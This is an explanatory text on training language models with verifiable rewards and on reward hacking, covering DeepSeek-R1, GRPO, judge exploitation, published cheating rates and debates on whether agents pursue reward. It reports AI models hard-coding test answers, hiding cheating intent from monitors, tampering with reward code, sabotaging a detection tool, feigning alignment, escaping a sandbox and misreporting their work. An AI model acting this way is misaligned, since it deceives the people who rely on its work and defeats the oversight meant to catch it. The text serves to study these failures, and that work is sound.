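For some tasks, a program can judge the result by checking, for example, whether a maths answer matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests. A reward that comes from such a check is a *verifiable reward*. Verifiable rewards are hand-written, like the rewards that learned reward models were meant to replace, but they have advantages for these tasks. A check takes very little computation, so an agent can practise on it millions of times. Unlike a learned reward model, it also doesn't become less reliable when the policy starts writing unfamiliar answers. For example, a program that compares the last line with the number 42 works the same way on a strange ten-page solution as on a familiar one.

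### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which made the method famous. DeepSeek began with a language model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reward had two parts:

- The *accuracy reward* depended on the final answer. In maths, the model had to put its answer in a set place, where a program could compare it with the correct one. In programming, the system ran the model's code on test cases.
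- The *format reward* was for writing the reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer.

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model at this stage. It said that such a model may be open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining it would need more computing and complicate the process.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. During training, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model also began to write much longer solutions, go back over its steps and try other approaches. It was not directly rewarded for doing these things, but they helped it get the right answer.

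The reward didn't depend on readable reasoning either, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was hard to follow and mixed several languages. To train the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with a small set of readable solutions and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. It also brought back learned reward models to make the answers helpful and harmless. According to the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination.

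A higher score after this kind of training doesn't prove that the check taught the model anything new. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with correct rewards, and its score on a maths test rose by 29 points. With random rewards, it still rose by 21. Training had apparently strengthened the model's existing and useful habit of writing code to work through problems. Random rewards did not produce the same gains in models from other families, so the result doesn't explain DeepSeek's. It does show that studies of verifiable rewards should compare them with useless ones.

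### Comparing answers with their group

A reward of 1 for a right answer means more on a hard question than on an easy one. PPO accounts for this with a critic, but DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which takes less compute. The policy generates several answers to the same question, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's estimate as the baseline.

Say the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.433:

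weight = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

Each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, as in REINFORCE. The weights depend on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
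|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The policy learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong. This is the old problem of sparse rewards. If a policy solves a problem one time in 100, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. The method therefore depends on a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

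Credit assignment is also crude, because every token in an answer gets the same weight. If a solution contains a mistake that cancels out later, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else, just as a win for Michie's matchboxes reinforced any bad moves made along the way.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A test is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Rogero's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

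Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the reward is 1 if it passes three tests and 0 otherwise. One program sorts the list and takes the middle number. Another stores the three expected answers and looks up the right one. Both get a reward of 1. A third is nearly correct but fails one test, so it gets 0, the same as a program that doesn't run.

If one program in a group of eight such programs works, two look up the answers and five fail, the average reward is 0.375 and each of the three passing programs gets a weight of 1.29. Two of those three cheat, so cheating gets twice as much total reinforcement as solving the problem. Comparing answers with their group removes noise from the reward, but it can't correct a reward given for cheating.

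One fix is to add tests that the agent can't see. These catch a program that only contains the answers to the visible tests, but they miss errors that no test covers. Hidden tests may also be less useful for detecting cheating than they seem. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and compared ways of detecting it. A language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

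The usual check in maths has a similar weakness, because it covers only the final answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiable rewards are narrow, though people often assume they are hard to exploit. A model can guess an answer, invent the reasoning and get the same reward as a model that worked it out. The paper sees this as a kind of compression, in which a reward reduces many qualities to one number. Good and bad behaviour can then get the same score, and training leads to whichever is easier to produce.

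They go further and call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence" of optimizing under such limits. That claim is too strong to apply to every task. If the answer is a whole number that the model can't look up or guess, solving the problem may be the easiest way to get the reward. The argument is much more convincing for long programming tasks, where an agent can often access the tests as well as the code.

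In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported one such case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, on programming tasks and rewarded it for passing tests. The model found shortcuts that earned the reward without solving the task. Some worked across many tasks, so cheating became widespread. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning. A weaker model caught 95% of this kind of cheating when it read that reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

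METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the same behaviour in finished models. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* reports that METR tested o3 before its release in April 2025 and found reward hacking in about 1–2% of attempts. In June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30% on a smaller set of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. If so, how honest a model appears in testing can depend heavily on how much of the check it can see.

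### Rubrics and judges

Most work has no single right answer, and no program can test, for example, whether a business plan is sensible. Developers who want something like a verifiable reward for such tasks have a language model grade the output against a rubric.

Breaking a judgement into small questions makes it easier to check, but it also lets the policy learn which items earn points. For example, an invented rubric for a question about a two-day headache gives 3 points for asking about warning signs, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 each for mentioning tension, migraine and dehydration. A careful answer that asks about warning signs, explains why tension is the likely cause and says when to see a doctor gets 8 out of 12. An answer that briefly covers every item gets 12. The rubric's writers can add a penalty for irrelevant causes, but only after they notice the problem, as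 with the boat and the bicycle.

A policy can also exploit the model that judges its answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. These judges sometimes accepted an "answer" that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing that a solution would follow. The team found this fault when a policy they were training collapsed into writing such phrases. Although the reference solutions were correct, the reward was only as reliable as the language model that compared them with the answers.

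In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rubric grading and model judges, along with learned reward models, as typical places for exploitation. The patterns they describe include hiding errors, complying selectively and manipulating the judge. They also warn that a policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots.

Efroni (2026) writes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable ways to catch cheating, and instead plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This doesn't really conflict with *EvilGenie*, where the judge did well on unambiguous cases. But many real cases are ambiguous, so developers can't assume a judge will do as well on them.

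A judge's verdicts also become less reliable once they are used for training. Baker and colleagues penalised an agent when a monitoring model saw an intention to cheat in the agent's reasoning. With strong enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing its intention down. The monitor was useful for observing the agent, but its verdict became another proxy once it was used as a reward. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

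### How common was cheating in 2026?

The US standards agency NIST notes that developers began to run into reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software, and that evaluators now have to look for loopholes too. Most published rates of reward hacking come from evaluations. No reward is changing the agent during an ordinary evaluation, so these rates directly measure only how a trained agent responds to a score or a rule, and are indirect evidence of what its training rewarded.

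*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information near the task or tamper with the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model with the highest rate was the one trained purely on automatic checks, which is suggestive, but the 13 models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a research model that had no later training in how to treat users. MIRI quotes the paper's further finding that in 72% of the cases the model gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in its reasoning, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

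The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity evaluations and counted an action as cheating if it was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited. All five tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

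METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did not result from a reward given at the time.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can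 still read how it worked.

The 33% is harder to interpret. Telling a model that work passing the visible tests will be accepted nearly makes passing them the whole task, and a human contractor might read the instruction the same way. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much such wording can matter. GPT-6 Astra played chess in a test of "your ability" with access to a chess engine, and it used the engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. Hoang then added a definition saying that the test was of the model's own thinking. In five new games, the model never used the engine, and lost. Five games is a tiny sample, but the change from every game to none is too large to attribute to luck. Clearer instructions won't always work, though. MIRI reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

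Outside evaluations, severe cases seem to be rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them, which is still a lot for a tool that a programmer may use many times a day. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the tests.

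### The Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its reward-hacking score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives figures for more of the models:

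| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here includes not only tampering with a scorer but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This was a bad way to free up space, but it didn't require fooling a scorer.

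The scores are too uncertain to separate models with similar results. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference is important to someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

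None of this accounts for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Some of the most capable models cheat the least, so training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The newer Claude and Gemini models in the table also cheat less than some older ones from the same companies. The tracker doesn't show how the developers achieved this, and its rates can't be fairly compared with the British institute's because the tasks were different.

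The low scores could also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. No direct evidence shows that recognising tests lowered its score on the tracker. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently at work, so a low rate in real use would be more reassuring.

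Gray Swan funds its own public tests and, according to the Albanian news site Albeu, says it keeps editorial control over the findings. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't entirely free of commercial interests.

### Rewards from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton want to extend verifiable rewards far beyond maths and code. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have learned most of what they can from human data and should now learn mainly from their own experience. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

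Silver and Sutton's main complaint about RLHF is that people usually judge an answer before anyone knows its consequences. Someone rating cake recipes may prefer the one that sounds better, without having eaten the cake to find out whether it worked. An agent that depends on these advance judgements can't discover a good idea that people fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded* rewards, which come from measured effects in the world. A health assistant's rewards could be based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's on exam results.

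This would help with answers like the false reassurance about the lump, which a user may like but a reward based on the user's later health would not favour. But if the consequences take five years to appear, the agent has to work out which of thousands of conversations caused them.

Someone also has to choose the measurements. A health assistant that gets a reward for every step the user takes will earn more reward by sending a user with flu out for a walk than by telling them to stay in bed. Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed measurement isn't enough. They propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward and adjusts the combination according to the user's feedback. If people showed signs of distress, the system could change the reward before much harm was done.

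In his 2025 essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the hardest part undone. He worries about the reward because he thinks agents could become extremely capable by learning from experience. Silver and Sutton describe where the signals would come from, but in his view they don't give a reward function that would make a very capable agent treat people well. Adding user feedback doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can get good feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user as well as by helping.

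Byrnes is also sceptical of Silver and Sutton's proposal to correct the reward later. A capable agent that wants to keep earning its current reward has a reason to hide problems that would lead people to change it. This objection assumes that the agent can anticipate the correction and that training has made it care about the reward or something close to it. The proposal is more reasonable for agents that can't plan that far ahead, since engineers already improve rewards by watching what goes wrong.

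## Does a trained system pursue its reward?

A reward function determines which policy is best, but training may produce a different one, which can earn plenty of reward without aiming to. Suppose an agent in the seven-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9, walks to the right exit every time. It may have learned to walk right, to find the exit marked "2", or to get as much reward as it can. In the training corridor, all three produce the same walk and the same return, so reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns.

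The differences appear only when the corridor changes. Imagine that the designer swaps the exits, or adds a button that gives the agent an extra 100 in reward, and that the agent knows about the change:

| What the agent learned | Exits swapped | Button added |
|---|---|---|
| Walk right | goes right and gets 1 | ignores the button |
| Find the exit marked "2" | goes left and gets 2 | ignores the button |
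| Get as much reward as possible | goes left and gets 2 | presses the button |

The optimal policy in the new corridor is to press the button. Whether a trained agent would do so depends on what it learned before the button was there.

### Running past the coin

The first experiments on this problem used small video-game agents and are now mainly of historical interest. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels full of obstacles and enemies. Each agent started on the left and got a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

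This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun case differs from that of the boat that circled in a lagoon because the reward in CoinRun was correct. The agent received reward only for reaching the coin.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, which makes the problem easy to miss. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

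Langosco's team found similar behaviour in other games. In one, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A single agent could also have more than one of these proxies. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic's values depended on location.

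Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But designers will only know to vary the coin's position if they realize that the agent might learn to seek a position instead of the coin. These agents also had no way to find out about the program that calculated their reward, so the experiments can't show whether a system that knows about its reward would pursue it.

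### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained system generally would not pursue its reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the room dirty rather than clean the room for no reward.

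In the policy-gradient rule, reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the policy. If a person rewards the robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever makes the robot recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It doesn't automatically make the robot think about reward. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later corrected this because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

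Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

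Turner thinks theorems like the guarantee for Q-learning have no bearing on real agents. The guarantee implies that an agent that tries every action infinitely often will find the reward button and learn its value, but an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. He adds that a clever robot that cares about clean rooms has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

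In 2023 Turner limited this argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The argument also holds only if the agent doesn't discover the button by accident early on, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He accepts that if an agent already acts because it expects reward, training can strengthen that motive. This exception may matter most for language models, which he had not yet analysed, because they are trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning starts, and some of that text is about reward.

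Critics also doubt that the argument holds for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In one example, a network plays thousands of short games with two slot machines, and the better machine changes from game to game. The network can't do well by always picking the same machine. It has to watch which one pays and switch to it, so PPO could train it to seek reward within each game. Because getting the reward is the task in these games, the network still wouldn't necessarily choose reward over the task if the two conflicted.

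### The case for taking over the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of agent, an idealized planner that infers its goal from its observations. When people send it a reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent rather than to bring about what pleased them, and no observation can prove that conclusion wrong.

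The main example in "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" is a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent gets it as its reward. The agent can't tell from past rewards whether they depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

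Some invented numbers show why it would try. Suppose that the box usually shows 0.8, that the agent thinks both explanations are equally likely, and that the test costs it 1 in lost reward. If the camera is what matters, the paper is worth an extra 0.2 per step from then on. With γ = 0.99 that adds up to 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, so the expected gain is

½ × 20 − 1 = 9

With γ = 0.5, the extra reward adds up to only 0.4, which is less than the reward lost by running the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss making agents short-sighted as a remedy, along with imitation learning and risk aversion, but they have concerns about all of them.

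The argument needs six assumptions, which in plain language are:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth the cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- The experiment is cheap.
- Its actions are varied enough that some way of taking control of the reward exists.
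- It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The last one matters because people would try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares their chances of succeeding to those of someone playing Go against AlphaGo.

Turner and Cohen could both be right about the agents they describe. Cohen's planner treats reward as information about its goal from the start, while Turner asks what a policy has become after many small updates. They disagree about whether training very capable systems will produce something like the planner. Defenders of Cohen's argument reply that it doesn't matter why an agent seeks reward, since even one that chases a high score only because it enjoys winning has a reason to interfere with the scoring.

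*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that most known reward hacking has been harmless and that developers can usually correct the objective, but argues that pursuing a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough. If Turner is right, a fixed reward function doesn't by itself give the trained system a fixed objective.

Philosophers face a similar problem with people. According to de Font Reaulx, whatever plays the role of reward in a human should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, and should also be something the person is trying to achieve. The taste of food might meet the first demand, but it doesn't explain well why people write novels.

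### From flattery to tampering

Language models made it possible to test some of this. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward, rather than finding an unintended way to earn it. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In an early task it got a reward for agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work.

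The researchers then gave the model a task its training hadn't covered, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, or less than 0.2%, while a model trained only to be helpful never did. Training the model not to flatter people made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

Both sides can use this result. The model had learned to cheat on easier tasks, and the habit carried over to something much more serious. But a system whose main goal was reward should have taken such an easy opportunity far more often than once in several hundred trials, if it understood what the code did.

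### When cheating changes other behaviour

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in some cases by adding documents about them to its training text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. One cheat was to make the program exit with a success signal before any tests ran.

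The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded:

- When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.
- When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to pretend to share its developers' aims.
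- It also cooperated with imaginary criminals.

Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but not on longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed only the training instructions. They told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand the environments. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They call this kind of instruction *inoculation prompting*.

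The reward function and the cheating it rewarded were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who break rules in one way often break them in others. Rewarding forbidden cheating therefore strengthened a generally dishonest character, while rewarding permitted cheating strengthened something closer to following instructions. This supports Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on what the system was doing, and in what context, when it received the reward.

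Inoculation leaves the reward flawed, so the model still gets credit for programs that don't work. A developer would also have to make sure that the model doesn't cheat without permission. The method is useful mainly because developers can't find every loophole.

### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how common such loopholes are. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

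To see what would happen without such checks, Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Opus models on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do potentially harmful things to get them. In simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face, it broke out of its sandbox, the isolated area where it was supposed to work, and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

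Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them behaved as badly. The comparison with the earlier version is more useful because the public models differ in many other ways. Anthropic's summary describes what the trained model did, but not how often it did so.

The researchers built this experiment to bring out bad behaviour. They chose every environment because it had a known loophole, whereas the April review flagged problems of any kind in only a little over a tenth of the normal mix of environments. Another language model simulated the results of all the tested model's actions, so the tested model never touched a real network and may have noticed this. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, rightly warned its readers not to conclude that the agents they use every day are looking for ways to cheat.

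The experiment also does not explain the real incidents of that summer, in which Claude models got into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible, but in September it assessed the incidents and found no single root cause. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### A habit, a character or a goal?

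These models might have learned a habit of exploiting graders, a generally worse character, or a goal of getting reward. The explanations overlap, and a single model could fit more than one. They do predict different results in some tests, provided that the model understands how it will be scored:

| Test | Habit of exploiting graders | Worse character | Goal of getting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
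| Honest work now scores higher than cheating | keeps trying the old tricks for a while | may still lie or do damage | switches to honest work |
| The task has no grader | works normally | may still lie or do damage | no reason to cheat, unless it suspects hidden scoring |
| It can have a high score for no work, or finish the work and get no score | depends on how much the choice resembles its training | hard to predict | takes the score |

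A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than any of these. If a model writes that it should edit the tests to get more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean success, copying the way people write about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

The 2025 results best fit a change in the model's character. If the model had simply learned to want reward, permission to cheat shouldn't have made so much difference, and sabotaging a detection tool earned the model no reward in the test. Its notes to an imaginary reviewer also look more like a habit than an attempt to get reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a habit could spread because a model that practises shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then use the same strategy elsewhere.

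The August 2026 model comes closest to a reward optimizer. In Turner's defence, one can argue that most reward hacking is still an attempt to pass a particular task, even if by dishonest means. Hard-coding the answers to a test doesn't show that a model would give up the task for a higher reward. Willingness to tamper in a simulation, after training on 80 exploitable environments, also doesn't show that a model would reliably choose reward in ordinary work.

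But those 80 environments also weaken Turner's argument about selection. He assumed that reward and the task go together, so that training couldn't favour one over the other. In an exploitable environment, a model that does the task as intended can earn less than one that pursues the score. Turner himself noted in 2022 that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because each skill helps with only a few tasks while attention to reward helps with all of them.

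The published evidence on the August model fits a broad habit of satisfying graders at least as well as it fits a goal of getting reward, and the first explanation requires fewer assumptions. Anthropic reports that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward seeking, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce either.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Developers can weaken a habit by closing the loopholes that reward it, and they can limit a change of character by changing the instructions during training. A system that pursued reward itself would be harder to correct, because it would behave well wherever it expected good behaviour to score highly, including in most of the tests meant to catch it.
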